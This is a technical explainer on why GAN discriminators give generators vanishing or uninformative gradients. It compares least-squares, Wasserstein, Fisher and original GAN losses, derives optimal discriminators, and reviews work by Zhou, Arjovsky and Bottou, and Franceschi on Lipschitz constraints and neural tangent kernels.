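# Uninformative gradients in GAN training: what least-squares and Wasserstein discriminators tell the generator

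## What the generator learns from the discriminator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce new samples, usually images, that resemble a collection of real ones. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, which trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, and the discriminator gives each sample, real or generated, a score. The discriminator is trained to widen the gap between the scores of real and generated samples, while the generator is trained to narrow it.

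GANs are known for being hard to train, and much of the difficulty comes from the signal the discriminator gives the generator. The generator has no access to the real data. For each sample it produces, it receives only the gradient of the discriminator's score at that sample, which gives the small change that would raise the score fastest and how fast the score would rise. A zero gradient leaves the generator unchanged. A gradient that points in a direction unrelated to the real data is harder to spot, because the generator still changes and the gradient's size doesn't show that the change is useless. *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (Zhou, Liang et al., 2019) named this problem "gradient uninformativeness" and proposed limiting the discriminator's steepness to fix it.

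### One round of training

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A small change to the image moves the point a small distance. The *support* of a distribution is the set of points where it has probability mass. Realistic photographs fill only a thin part of the space of possible images, so the support of the real data is small, and the generator's samples start out outside it.

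In each round of training, the generator $g$ first turns a batch of random vectors $z$ into generated samples $x = g(z)$. The discriminator $f$ scores these and an equally large batch of real data, and its weights are adjusted slightly to lower its loss. After a prescribed number of these discriminator steps, the discriminator is frozen. The generator then produces new samples from fresh random vectors, the discriminator scores them, and the generator's weights are adjusted slightly to lower the generator's own loss. Goodfellow and colleagues took one discriminator step per generator step, which required the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion every round would have taken far too much computation, and on a finite dataset it would have overfitted.

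Zhou and colleagues write both losses in a form general enough to cover most GANs. With a small change of symbols, it is

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\phi_g(f(g(z)))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_r}\big[\phi_r(f(x))\big], \qquad \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\psi(f(g(z)))\big].$$

$P_r$ is the distribution of real data, and $P_g$ is the distribution of generated samples. The functions $\phi_r$ and $\phi_g$ turn the scores of real and generated samples, respectively, into losses for the discriminator, and $\psi$ turns the score of a generated sample into a loss for the generator. The real data appear only in the discriminator's loss, so the generator can learn about them only through $f$.

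### A number times a direction

Plot the discriminator's score as a height above the space of samples and the result is a landscape, the *value surface*. (It is unrelated to the "value function" of GAN theory, which in Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) means the discriminator's payoff in the game between the two networks.) A generated sample $x$ sits at some spot on this surface, and the chain rule of calculus gives the signal it receives:

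$$\nabla_x\, \psi(f(x)) = \psi'(f(x)) \cdot \nabla f(x).$$

The factor $\psi'(f(x))$ is a single number that depends on the score at $x$ and on the generator's loss. The factor $\nabla f(x)$ is a vector with as many components as $x$, and it points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Multiplying by $\psi'(f(x))$ can change the vector's length or reverse it, but cannot otherwise change its direction. This number is usually negative, so the generator lowers its loss by raising the score. For example, if $\psi'(f(x)) = -0.5$ and $\nabla f(x) = (3, 4)$, the loss falls fastest along $(1.5, 2)$, and a generator step pushes the sample in that direction.

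The gradient at a sample $x$ reaches the generator's weights through one more factor, which Shirvani describes as how $x$ moves when the weights move. Because all samples come from the same weights, each update combines the gradients from the whole batch, and no sample moves exactly as its own gradient alone would move it. The extra factor contains no information about the real data, so it cannot correct bad gradients.

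### Three GANs in one notation

The original, least-squares and Wasserstein GANs differ in their choice of $\phi_g$, $\phi_r$ and $\psi$, and in whether they constrain the shape of $f$. In the table, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any score to a number between 0 and 1. In the original GAN, $\sigma(f(x))$ is the estimated probability that $x$ is real.

| GAN | $\phi_g$ (generated) | $\phi_r$ (real) | $\psi$ (generator) | The number $\psi'$ | Limit on $f$ |
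|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, minimax form | $-\log\sigma(-f)$ | $-\log\sigma(f)$ | $\log\sigma(-f)$ | $-\sigma(f)$ | none |
| Original, non-saturating form | $-\log\sigma(-f)$ | $-\log\sigma(f)$ | $-\log\sigma(f)$ | $-\sigma(-f)$ | none |
| Least-squares | $\tfrac12(f-a)^2$ | $\tfrac12(f-b)^2$ | $\tfrac12(f-c)^2$ | $f-c$ | none |
| Wasserstein | $f$ | $-f$ | $-f$ | $-1$ | Lipschitz constant at most 1 |

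The original GAN has two rows because it has two generator losses, minimax and non-saturating. Early in training, the generated samples are poor and the discriminator confidently rejects them. A score of −10 corresponds to a probability of about 0.00005 that the sample is real, and under the minimax loss $\psi'$ is then only about −0.00005, so the samples that most need to move get almost no gradient. "Generative Adversarial Nets" therefore switches the generator to the non-saturating loss, under which $\psi'$ is about −0.99995 for the same sample.

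*Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2016) addresses generated samples that score well but still lie far from any real one. At a score of +10, the non-saturating loss gives such a sample a factor of only −0.00005, so it barely moves. With squared error, the discriminator is trained to score generated samples $a$ and real ones $b$, while the generator is trained to make its samples score $c$. The factor is then proportional to the difference between a sample's score and $c$, and is zero only when the two are equal. Mao and colleagues tried $a=-1$, $b=1$, $c=0$, which with an optimal discriminator makes the generator's loss equivalent to a Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions. They found similar performance with the simpler targets $a=0$, $b=c=1$, and used those for their experiments.

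Mao and colleagues' case for squared error assumes that, in successful training, the boundary between "real" and "generated" scores runs through the real data. The loss pulls a generated sample that scores high but lies far from the real data back towards this boundary, and they reason that this brings it nearer the real data. The assumption is about the shape of the value surface, and the choice of $\psi$ does not make it true.

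In the Wasserstein GAN, which Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou proposed in *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), the number is always −1, so the generator's loss can neither weaken nor strengthen the signal. The losses are bare scores, and they create a difficulty of their own: the discriminator could lower its loss without end just by multiplying all its scores by a larger constant. So the method limits how steep $f$ may be. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the smallest $k$ for which

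$$|f(x_1) - f(x_2)| \le k\,\|x_1 - x_2\| \quad \text{for all } x_1, x_2,$$

or in words, the largest rate at which the value can change per unit of distance. If $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and scores 2 at some point, its score ten units away lies between −8 and 12. With $k$ capped at 1, the largest gap the discriminator can open between the average real score and the average generated score equals the *Wasserstein-1 distance*, the least total of mass times distance needed to turn one distribution into the other. Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, explains the usual change of vocabulary here: the scoring network in a Wasserstein GAN goes by the name *critic*, since its output is an unbounded score and no longer a probability. Below, a critic is any discriminator with a limit on its steepness.

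Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou reported that the Wasserstein GAN trained more stably and produced meaningful learning curves that were useful for debugging. They also reported that it eliminated mode collapse, in which a GAN trained on a varied dataset produces only a few kinds of sample.

### Two ways for the signal to fail

*Gradient vanishing* means that the signal reaching the generator is close to zero. *Gradient uninformativeness* means that the direction of the discriminator's gradient at a generated sample carries no information about where the real data lie. Zhou and colleagues call the two issues "orthogonal", and a small example shows why. Suppose a plane has one generated sample at the origin and one real sample ten units to the east.

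Suppose first that the score climbs steadily eastward, from −10 at the generated sample to +10 at the real one. Its slope is 2 and points directly toward the real sample. Under the original minimax loss, though, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score is about −0.00005 at a score of −10, so the gradient at the sample has a size of roughly 0.0001 and the generator barely moves. Switching to the non-saturating loss brings the size back to about 2 without changing the direction. The minimax gradient vanishes here but is still informative, so a better $\psi$ fixes the problem.

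Suppose a least-squares discriminator with targets 0 and 1 scores the generated sample, at the origin, exactly 0 and the real sample exactly 1. Its loss is zero, so further training has nothing to correct. Suppose also that its score happens to rise to the north at the origin with a slope of 3. The derivative of the generator's loss $\psi$ at a score of 0 is −1, so the generated sample gets a push of size 3 due north. If the real sample were instead to the west, or a hundred units to the south, the discriminator could still score it 1 and have zero loss with the same slope at the origin. The push therefore carries no information about where the real data are. Changing $\psi$ can make the push longer or shorter, or reverse it to the south, but cannot turn it east.

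Both the sketch and the formal definition use the *optimal discriminator* $f^*$, which minimizes its own loss for a fixed generator. When $f$ is unrestricted, the best score at each point depends only on the amount of real and generated mass there. Outside both supports, the loss does not constrain the score. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in a 2014 proof that the discriminator need not be defined there, but they drew no conclusion about the slopes.

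Gradients can be uninformative even when the real and generated distributions have the same support, whereas vanishing gradients show up when the supports fail to overlap. Zhou and colleagues show this with an idealized case in which both distributions sit on the same set of isolated points but put different amounts of mass on each. The optimal scores are then moderate, so $\psi'$ stays well away from zero even in the original GAN. However, the loss does not determine the score anywhere between the points, which leaves the slope at each point arbitrary. In their comparison of GAN types, the original GAN has both vanishing and uninformative gradients, the least-squares GAN has only uninformative gradients, and the Wasserstein GAN has neither problem.

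The definition is about $f^*$, but no one trains a discriminator all the way to $f^*$. A half-trained discriminator may well slope towards the real data, and unconstrained GANs produced good images for years. Calling the gradient uninformative means that nothing in the loss makes it point towards the real data, though it still can.

### Where the name comes from

Before 2018, most explanations of GAN failure focused on the distance between the real and generated distributions. Goodfellow and colleagues had proved that the generated distribution converges to the real one if the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round and each update improves the generated distribution directly. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* acknowledges that this proof does not carry over to practice, where updates change the weights of neural networks. In 2017, Arjovsky and Bottou argued that the supports of the two distributions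 hardly overlap, so a nearly perfect discriminator exists and the distance that the original GAN minimizes stays flat as the generator changes. On this account, the remedy was a better distance, and the natural candidate was the Wasserstein distance, which keeps changing as disjoint distributions approach each other.

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2018) disputed that diagnosis in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Continuity in Generative Adversarial Nets*, a preprint from largely the same team as the 2019 paper. They split the generator's signal into a scalar and a direction, set the scalar aside as out of scope, and observed that the non-saturating and least-squares losses had repaired only the scalar. They also argued that a good distance is not enough, because the generator moves samples along $\nabla f$. A distance can be smooth, with its only minimum at a perfect match, while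 $\nabla f$ gives the samples no useful direction. As evidence, they wrote the Wasserstein distance in an equivalent form with a looser constraint and showed that the same distance then comes with uninformative gradients. On their reading, a Wasserstein GAN works because of the Lipschitz constraint rather than the distance.

In their preprint, Zhou and colleagues called the gradient "not reliable". They introduced the phrase "gradient uninformativeness" in the version they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019, which also added the explicit contrast with vanishing gradients and the case of the shared isolated points. The 2019 paper acknowledges that Unterthiner and colleagues had already argued in 2017 that discriminator gradients are unreliable, to motivate their Coulomb GAN, but Zhou and colleagues found those arguments "not thorough". Their own contribution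 was to tie the failure to the absence of a Lipschitz constraint, and to prove that for a broad family of losses such a constraint makes the optimal critic's gradient at a generated sample point towards some real sample, provided the gradient is not zero.

The term applies to unconstrained discriminators, and the constraint is supposed to fix the problem. Yet constrained critics often guide generators badly too. Shirvani reports that the original way of enforcing the constraint, clipping every critic weight to a fixed interval, can produce poor samples or prevent convergence. Chen calls clipping a crude method that can reduce the critic's capacity and destabilize training. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Divergence for GANs*, found the constraint "very challenging to approximate" and designed an objective that does without it.

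Zhou and colleagues advocate limiting the critic's slope, but in their 2018 preprint they report that the three standard ways of doing so at the time all failed to reach the optimal critic in many of their synthetic experiments, which were small enough to check. Those methods were spectral normalization, which rescales the critic's weight matrices, and two penalties on the size of the critic's gradient. In their 2019 paper, they add that with one of their losses, an exponential, training on real images diverged under either gradient penalty and converged once they penalized only the steepest slope they sampled.

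The theorems hold for a critic that is exactly optimal and exactly satisfies its constraint, and training meets neither condition. This gap may explain all the bad guidance the generator gets. It may also be that even a perfect critic's gradient, which points at a real sample, lacks information the generator needs.

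## Why an unconstrained discriminator cannot say where the data are

An unconstrained discriminator can take any value at one point, whatever its values elsewhere. The optimal discriminator is therefore easy to derive exactly, and the formula shows why the discriminator's slope at a generated sample can be unrelated to the real data.

### The best score at a single point

For a least-squares GAN with target $a$ for generated samples and $b$ for real ones, the discriminator's loss is an integral over the space of samples:

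$$J(f) = \int \Big[\tfrac12 P_g(x)\,(f(x)-a)^2 + \tfrac12 P_r(x)\,(f(x)-b)^2\Big]\,dx.$$

Here $P_g(x)$ and $P_r(x)$ stand for densities, the amounts of generated and real probability mass per unit of volume around $x$. No term links the score at one point to the score at another, so the integral is smallest when the bracket is smallest at each $x$ separately. Fix a point $x$ and write $t$ for its score. The derivative of the bracket with respect to $t$ is

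$$P_g(x)\,(t-a) + P_r(x)\,(t-b),$$

and the second derivative is $P_g(x)+P_r(x)$. If at least one density is positive at $x$, the bracket therefore has a single minimum, at the score where the first derivative is zero:

$$f^*(x) = \frac{a\,P_g(x) + b\,P_r(x)}{P_g(x)+P_r(x)}.$$

Mao and colleagues stated this formula when they introduced the least-squares GAN, and *On the Effectiveness of Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2017) added the pointwise proof. The optimal score is the average of the two targets, weighted by the densities. If $a=-1$ and $b=1$, a point where the real density is three times the generated density scores 0.5, and a point where the two are equal scores 0. Where both densities are zero, the bracket is zero for every $t$, so the loss does not determine the score.

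The formula depends only on the two densities at $x$. The same is true of every unconstrained GAN of the general form, because the best score at $x$ is the $t$ that minimizes $P_g(x)\phi_g(t) + P_r(x)\phi_r(t)$. For the original GAN, this gives $f^*(x) = \log\big(P_r(x)/P_g(x)\big)$.

### Moving the data changes nothing

Suppose that samples are single numbers and the targets are −1 for generated samples and +1 for real ones. Generated samples are uniform on [0, 1], and real ones on [3, 4]. Between 0 and 1 the generated density is 1 and the real density is 0, so the optimal score is −1. Between 3 and 4 the optimal score is +1. Since the score is constant across [0, 1], its slope is zero at every generated sample inside the interval, and so is the gradient that reaches the generator.

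If the real data move to [30, 31], the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions rises from 3 to 30. On [0, 1], however, the generated density is still 1 and the real density is still 0, so the score is still −1 and its slope is still zero. The same is true if the real data move to [−4, −3], even though the generator should then shift its samples the opposite way. The Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence that corresponds to these targets equals 2 in all three cases.

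Zhou and colleagues give the general condition. The gradient of $f^*$ at a generated sample carries no information about the real distribution if some small ball around the sample contains no real data, except possibly at the sample itself. The typical case is when the real and generated distributions have disjoint supports.

### A nonzero factor times a zero slope

The example appears to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the least-squares GAN has no vanishing gradients, since the generator here receives a gradient of exactly zero.

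Zhou and colleagues' conclusion is about the factor $\psi'$. At the optimum, every generated sample outside the real support scores $a$, so $\psi' = a - c$, which is −1 for both sets of targets that Mao and colleagues tried. Squared error keeps this factor away from zero, but where the discriminator is flat its gradient is zero, so the product is also zero. Zhou and colleagues define gradient vanishing in terms of the scalar factor "or the overall scale" of the gradient, and by overall scale the least-squares GAN has a vanishing gradient in this example too.

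### When the distributions overlap

If both distributions have smooth densities over the same region, the loss determines the score throughout that region, and the score's gradient is informative. If $r(x) = P_r(x)/P_g(x)$ is the ratio of the densities, the least-squares score with targets −1 and +1 is $(r-1)/(r+1)$, and the original GAN's score is $\log r$. Both scores increase with $r$, so their gradients point in the direction in which $r$ rises fastest and push a generated sample towards nearby places where real data are more common relative to generated samples.

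Because the gradient depends only on nearby densities, it can fail to direct samples to where they are needed. Zhou and colleagues consider real and generated data that are both spread evenly over the same two separate regions, but in different proportions. Suppose each region is an interval of length 1, the real data are split 50–50 between them, and the generator puts 80% of its samples in region A and 20% in region B. The optimal score is then about −0.23 throughout A and 0.43 throughout B. The score is correctly higher in the under-supplied region, but it is flat inside both regions, so samples in A get no gradient towards B.

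Zhou and colleagues argue in a 2018 preprint that this locality is a fundamental cause of mode collapse. Their example has real data in two distant Gaussian clusters, A and B, and a generator whose samples lie near A. The gradients pull the samples to A and leave them there. To see how weak the pull of B can be, suppose both clusters have a standard deviation of 1, their centres are ten units apart, and the generator already matches A perfectly but misses B. At the centre of A, the least-squares score slopes towards B with a steepness of only about $10^{-21}$. The slope becomes appreciable only around the midpoint, five standard deviations from the centre of A, where fewer than one generated sample in a million lands.

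This account of the optimal discriminator is hard to dispute, but it is an incomplete explanation of mode collapse in practice. In both the original and least-squares GANs, the optimal discriminator's value at a point depends only on the real and generated densities there, yet the two GANs collapse at very different rates. Mao and colleagues trained both on eight Gaussian clusters in a plane, using the same small networks and the non-saturating loss for the original GAN. They ran each model 100 times and checked the generated distribution every 5,000 iterations. The original GAN produced samples around only one or two clusters at some point in 99 runs, and the least-squares GAN did so in 5.

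Since the gradients of the two optimal discriminators point the same way, the difference must come from something else, such as the factor $\psi'$ or neither discriminator being at its optimum. Mao and colleagues attribute it to their divergence, which, unlike the original GAN's, does not push the generator to avoid every place where real data are scarce. But a divergence describes the generator's loss only when the discriminator is optimal, so this explanation is also uncertain when it is not.

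### Fisher GAN: a constraint with the same fault

Constraining the discriminator does not help if the constraint leaves scores at different points independent of each other. Mroueh and Sercu (2017), in *Fisher GAN*, wanted the stability of a Wasserstein GAN without the cost of a gradient penalty or the lost capacity that comes with clipping weights. Their discriminator maximizes the gap between the average real score and the average generated score, as in a Wasserstein GAN, but the limit is on the size of the scores:

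$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_r}\big[f(x)^2\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_g}\big[f(x)^2\big] = 1.$$

They proved that the optimal discriminator is

$$f^*(x) = \frac{1}{\chi_2}\cdot\frac{P_r(x)-P_g(x)}{\tfrac12\big(P_r(x)+P_g(x)\big)},$$

where $\chi_2$ is a single number, the chi-squared distance between the two distributions. Apart from the constant $2/\chi_2$, this is the least-squares optimum with targets −1 and +1. When the supports are disjoint, $\chi_2$ equals 2 and the two are identical, so in the interval example the Fisher GAN's score is also −1 across [0, 1], wherever the real data are. The constraint caps an average of squared scores, and no part of it compares the score at one place with the score at another.

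*Sobolev GAN* (2017) generalizes the result by replacing the average of the two distributions with any reference distribution $\mu$, which makes the optimal score proportional to $(P_r - P_g)/\mu$. If $\mu$ covers the whole space, the formula also determines the score in the gap between the real and generated data. Zhou and colleagues note that this score is 0 throughout the gap, so its gradient there gives the generator no direction towards the real data. They add that a uniform $\mu$ makes matters worse in the two-cluster example, where many generated samples relatively far from cluster A move away from it, but not necessarily towards B.

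### Why the supports rarely overlap

This problem matters more when the real and generated distributions don't overlap. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) argue in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that they almost never overlap in any useful sense.

Arjovsky and Bottou start from the fact that a generator's input usually has far fewer dimensions than its output. For example, a generator might turn 100 random numbers into an image of 3,072 numbers. They prove that, for standard neural networks, the set of images such a generator can produce has at most as many dimensions as the input, so it takes up zero volume in the space of images. They rely on earlier evidence that real data also concentrate on a low-dimensional set.

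Two such thin sets can still cross, as when two curves in a plane meet at a point or two surfaces in a room meet along a line. But to coincide over a whole stretch, they would have to line up exactly, and an arbitrarily small random shift destroys that alignment with probability 1. Their intersection then has fewer dimensions than either set, so it contains none of the probability mass as long as each distribution spreads smoothly over its own set.

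A discriminator can perfectly separate real from generated samples if the supports of their distributions are a distance $\delta > 0$ apart. Arjovsky and Bottou construct one, writing $D = \sigma(f)$ for the probability that a sample is real. They thicken each support by $\delta/3$ in every direction, which leaves a gap, and choose a smooth function $D^*$ that is 1 on the thickened real support and 0 on the thickened generated one. $D^*$ is constant in a small ball around every sample, so its gradient is zero at all of them. A further theorem extends the result to thin supports that cross without aligning, where the gradient is zero almost everywhere on both.

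The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original GAN minimizes when its discriminator is optimal, therefore equals $\log 2$ for any such pair, even if the generated images already look excellent.

### Near-perfect discriminators

No trained network reaches $D^*$ exactly, so Arjovsky and Bottou bound the generator's gradient for a discriminator close to it. Suppose that $D$ and $D^*$ differ by less than $\varepsilon$ at every point, adding together the difference in value and the difference in slope. Suppose also that $M$ bounds how strongly generated samples move when the generator's weights change, in the root-mean-square sense. Then, under the minimax loss, the size of the gradient on the generator's weights is less than

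$$M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The bound follows from the chain rule. The loss at a generated sample is $\log(1-D)$, so the size of its gradient is at most the slope of $D$ divided by $1-D$, times the rate at which the sample moves as the generator's parameters change. Around generated samples, $D^*$ is 0 and flat, and $D$ is within $\varepsilon$ of it in both value and slope. The slope of $D$ is therefore below $\varepsilon$, and $1-D$ is above $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the gradient is smaller than about $0.0101\,M$, and it goes to zero as the discriminator improves. The user must therefore choose between an inaccurate discriminator and one that gives almost no gradient.

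The non-saturating loss, $-\log D$, was supposed to remove that choice. For distributions with overlapping densities and an optimal discriminator, Arjovsky and Bottou show that its gradient is the gradient of

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_g\,\|\,P_r) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(P_g\,\|\,P_r).$$

The Jensen–Shannon term has the wrong sign, so it pushes the two distributions apart. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term heavily penalizes samples that look fake but only slightly penalizes missing parts of the real data, which fits the common experience that GANs make good pictures with little variety.

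For disjoint or unaligned supports, "Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks" models the imperfect discriminator as the optimal discriminator $D^*$ plus random noise, with independent noise in the value and in the slope at every point. The gradient of $-\log D$ is then the ratio of two zero-centred random quantities and follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. If the updates are clipped to a fixed range, their expected value is zero.

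Arjovsky and Bottou concede that the independence assumption is too strong, and it fails for a real network. If the discriminator is $D = \sigma(f)$, its slope is $\nabla D = D(1-D)\nabla f$, which shrinks along with $D$ as $D$ approaches zero. The ratio $\nabla D / D$ is then $(1-D)\nabla f$, which is large only if the score $f$ is steep, so the theorem is better read as a warning than as a description of training.

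### Retraining a discriminator against a frozen generator

Arjovsky and Bottou also checked what happens in real networks. They trained a DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN for images, and froze copies of its generator after 1, 10 and 25 epochs (passes through the training data). They then trained a discriminator from scratch against each copy.

The discriminator's error fell quickly towards zero in every case, even against the generator trained for 25 epochs, whose samples were already very good. Its accuracy sometimes reached 1 in fewer than 50 iterations. Under the minimax loss, the generator's gradient shrank quickly, in the best case by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator iterations. Under the non-saturating loss, the gradient grew quickly and became noisier, except when the DCGAN had already converged. Updates with these gradients noticeably lowered sample quality.

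The results support the claim that near-perfect discrimination is easy and hurts the generator, but the two gradient measurements together also show that the score was not flat. At a confidently rejected sample, the minimax loss multiplies the slope of the score by the tiny factor $\sigma(f)$, while the non-saturating loss leaves the slope almost unchanged. A flat score would have sent both gradients to zero, but the non-saturating gradient grew. The slope must therefore have been large, and the minimax gradient must have shrunk by five orders of magnitude because of the factor $\sigma(f)$.

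This is consistent with the theorems, which concern the probability $D$. A score of −10 with a slope of 2 gives $D$ a slope of less than 0.0001. The experiment does not show whether the steep score's gradient pointed in a useful direction. The drop in sample quality suggests that it did not, but steps that were too large could also have caused the drop.

Arjovsky and Bottou's remedy was to add noise to the discriminator's inputs so that the two distributions overlap everywhere. They prove that with Gaussian noise the optimal discriminator's gradient pushes generated samples towards real ones, giving more weight to those that are close and probable, and away from other generated samples. So a pointwise optimum can carry information about location once noise spreads each real point across the space. With one generated and one real sample a distance $d$ apart, and noise of standard deviation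 $s$, the original GAN's optimal score rises towards the real sample with slope $d/s^2$. The least-squares score also rises towards the real sample, but its slope at the generated sample shrinks as the distance grows. For $s=1$, that slope is about 0.065 when $d=3$ and around $10^{-194}$ when $d=30$.

### Zero is one slope among infinitely many

Even without thin supports, an unconstrained discriminator can separate real from generated samples perfectly, because training uses a finite number of samples. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (Sinn and Rawat, 2017) derives the original GAN's optimal discriminator for a finite set of real and generated samples. At each sample point, the optimal $D$ is the fraction of samples there that are real. If both distributions are continuous, real and generated samples never coincide, so $D$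 is 1 at every real sample and 0 at every generated one. This holds even for two Gaussians that overlap completely, since batches drawn from them are still sets of isolated points. Adding noise to the samples once, before training, does not change this, because the noisy samples are also isolated points.

Sinn and Rawat present this as a simple explanation of vanishing gradients. Their theorem also states that the value of $D$ at all other points is arbitrary, and a function with arbitrary values around a sample has an arbitrary slope at that sample. Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2022), in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*, make this central to their criticism of earlier theory. Their Proposition 1 assumes a finite training set and a discriminator that can be any square-integrable function. The loss depends only on the discriminator's scores at the training points, so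 the problem has either no optimal solution or infinitely many, all of which agree at those points.

One generated sample at 0 and one real sample at 3 are enough to see it. With least-squares targets −1 and +1, take

$$f_s(x) = -1 + s\,x + \frac{2-3s}{9}\,x^2.$$

For every $s$, this function scores −1 at 0 and +1 at 3, so its loss is zero. (It can level off outside some large interval, which keeps it square-integrable.) Its slope at the generated sample is $s$. Setting $s=0$ gives a zero gradient, as in Arjovsky and Bottou's construction. Setting $s=2/3$ gives a straight line that climbs to the real sample, and $s=-5$ sends the generated sample away from the real one. The loss is the same for all of them. The original GAN has no optimal discriminator here, because the discriminator can always lower its loss by pushing the two scores further towards plus and minus infinity.

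The flat score in the interval example depended on generated samples filling the whole interval. With a batch of 64 samples, the loss would fix the score at only those 64 points and leave its slope at each of them undetermined. For images, even unlimited samples would leave part of the slope undetermined. On a thin support, the loss fixes how the score changes along the support but not in the directions that lead off it, and a sample has to move in those directions to reach real data elsewhere. In an appendix, Arjovsky and Bottou call the discriminator's values outside the two supports "irrelevant", which is true for the discriminator's loss, but the generator's gradient depends on those values.

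Franceschi and colleagues also argue that a constant divergence does not imply a zero gradient. The divergence describes the generator's loss when the discriminator is re-optimized after every change in the generator. In training, the discriminator stays fixed during the generator's step, so the generator follows the gradient of that fixed discriminator. In the example above, the divergence stays at 2 as the generated sample moves, as long as it doesn't land on the real one, but the sample still receives a gradient of size $|s|$. This helps explain why unconstrained GANs such as DCGAN could train at all, which should have been impossible under the theory of constant divergences.

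The proof of ill-posedness weakens the vanishing-gradient account and supports the uninformativeness account. If the loss does not determine the discriminator's slope, then any useful direction in an unconstrained GAN must come from the discriminator's architecture, its initial weights, or the number and kind of training steps it takes. Franceschi and colleagues conclude that no analysis of the loss alone can determine what the generator learns.

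## What trained least-squares discriminators look like away from the data

Two groups have studied the slope of a trained discriminator where the loss doesn't determine it. Zhou and colleagues trained discriminators with several networks and optimizers, plotted them, and saw mostly noise. Franceschi and colleagues derived what a very wide network learns and concluded that its gradients can train a generator without any Lipschitz constraint.

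### Five training settings

Zhou and colleagues used the least-squares GAN to represent every GAN with an unconstrained discriminator because its optimal discriminator is relatively simple. They regard the behaviour of the others as "essentially identical". That claim is reasonable for optimal discriminators, whose gradients point the same way, but riskier for trained GANs, since Mao and colleagues saw the original GAN collapse far more often than the least-squares one.

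The data were synthetic and simple enough to plot. Each picture shows the value surface and the gradients at the generated samples. An appendix repeats the experiment with five settings:

| Optimizer | Learning rate | Activation | Units per layer | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.01 | ReLU | 1,024 | 1 |
| Adam | 0.01 | ReLU | 1,024 | 4 |
| Adam | 0.00001 | ReLU | 1,024 | 4 |
| SGD | 0.001 | SELU | 128 | 64 |
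| SGD | 0.0001 | SELU | 128 | 64 |

ReLU and SELU are activation functions, which each unit of a network applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, while SELU gives nonzero outputs for negative inputs and keeps the size of signals stable across many layers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the weight moves by roughly the learning rate regardless of gradient size.

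The first two settings differ only in depth. Going from one layer to four increases the number of weights from a few thousand to about three million, so the network's output surface can bend much more sharply. The third setting keeps the larger network but cuts the learning rate by a factor of 1,000, so a weight needs about a thousand steps to move as far as it could in one before. The last two settings change the optimizer, activation, width and depth all at once, and differ from each other only in learning rate, by a factor of ten.

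Zhou and colleagues describe the five surfaces together, calling the gradient "very random" and highly sensitive to the settings. They add that even when a network is large enough to come close to the optimal scores, the optimizer and the architecture strongly affect how it gets there and how it behaves where the theory leaves the gradient undefined. They saw the same noise in their example of two regions with different proportions of real and generated data, both inside the regions, where the optimal score is flat, and at the edges, where its slope is undefined.

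This evidence is purely visual, and the appendix gives no measurement such as the angle between each gradient and the direction of the nearest real sample. Its captions also omit the number of training steps, so a reader can't tell whether Adam with a learning rate of 0.00001 produced a fully trained discriminator or one that had barely left its starting weights. The pictures do support the inference that the data alone don't determine the gradients, because the gradients change with the optimizer and the network.

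In their 2018 preprint, Zhou and colleagues reported that a simple discriminator with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations, trained by Adam at a relatively high learning rate, tends to produce a fairly smooth surface that rises from the generated data to the real data. The first setting in the table matches these conditions most closely. When they switched the discriminator to swish, a more strongly nonlinear activation, unconstrained GANs were very likely to fail, while GANs with a Lipschitz constraint still worked. They attribute the success of unconstrained GANs to extensive tuning and to the common practice of keeping the discriminator too weak to reach its optimum.

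### How a network fills in the gaps

A discriminator cannot change its score at one sample in isolation, because the score everywhere depends on the same weights. The *neural tangent kernel* measures how far a change at one point spreads to another. For a discriminator with weights $\theta$, it is

$$k(x,x') = \partial_\theta f(x)\cdot\partial_\theta f(x').$$

A small training step to raise the score at $x'$ changes the score at $x$ in proportion to $k(x,x')$. If $k(x,x')$ is large and positive, the two scores rise together, and if it is zero, training on $x'$ does not change the score at $x$.

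The kernel of an ordinary network changes during training, which makes the trained network hard to predict. Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, where it depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights. Franceschi and colleagues used this limit to describe the discriminator between two generator updates.

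For the least-squares GAN, they take targets of −1 for generated samples and +1 for real ones, and squared errors without the factor ½. Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the training points, half of them generated and half real, and let $\rho(x_i)$ be the optimal score at each, which is −1 or +1 when no real and generated samples coincide. While the network trains, the score at any point $x$, including points far from the data, changes at the rate

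$$\partial_t f_t(x) = 4\,\big(T(\rho - f_t)\big)(x), \qquad (T h)(x) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} k(x,x_i)\,h(x_i).$$

The operator $T$ takes a set of errors at the training points and spreads them over the whole space, by placing a copy of the kernel on each training point and weighting it by the error there. The equation has the exact solution

$$f_t = \exp(-4tT)\,(f_0-\rho)+\rho.$$

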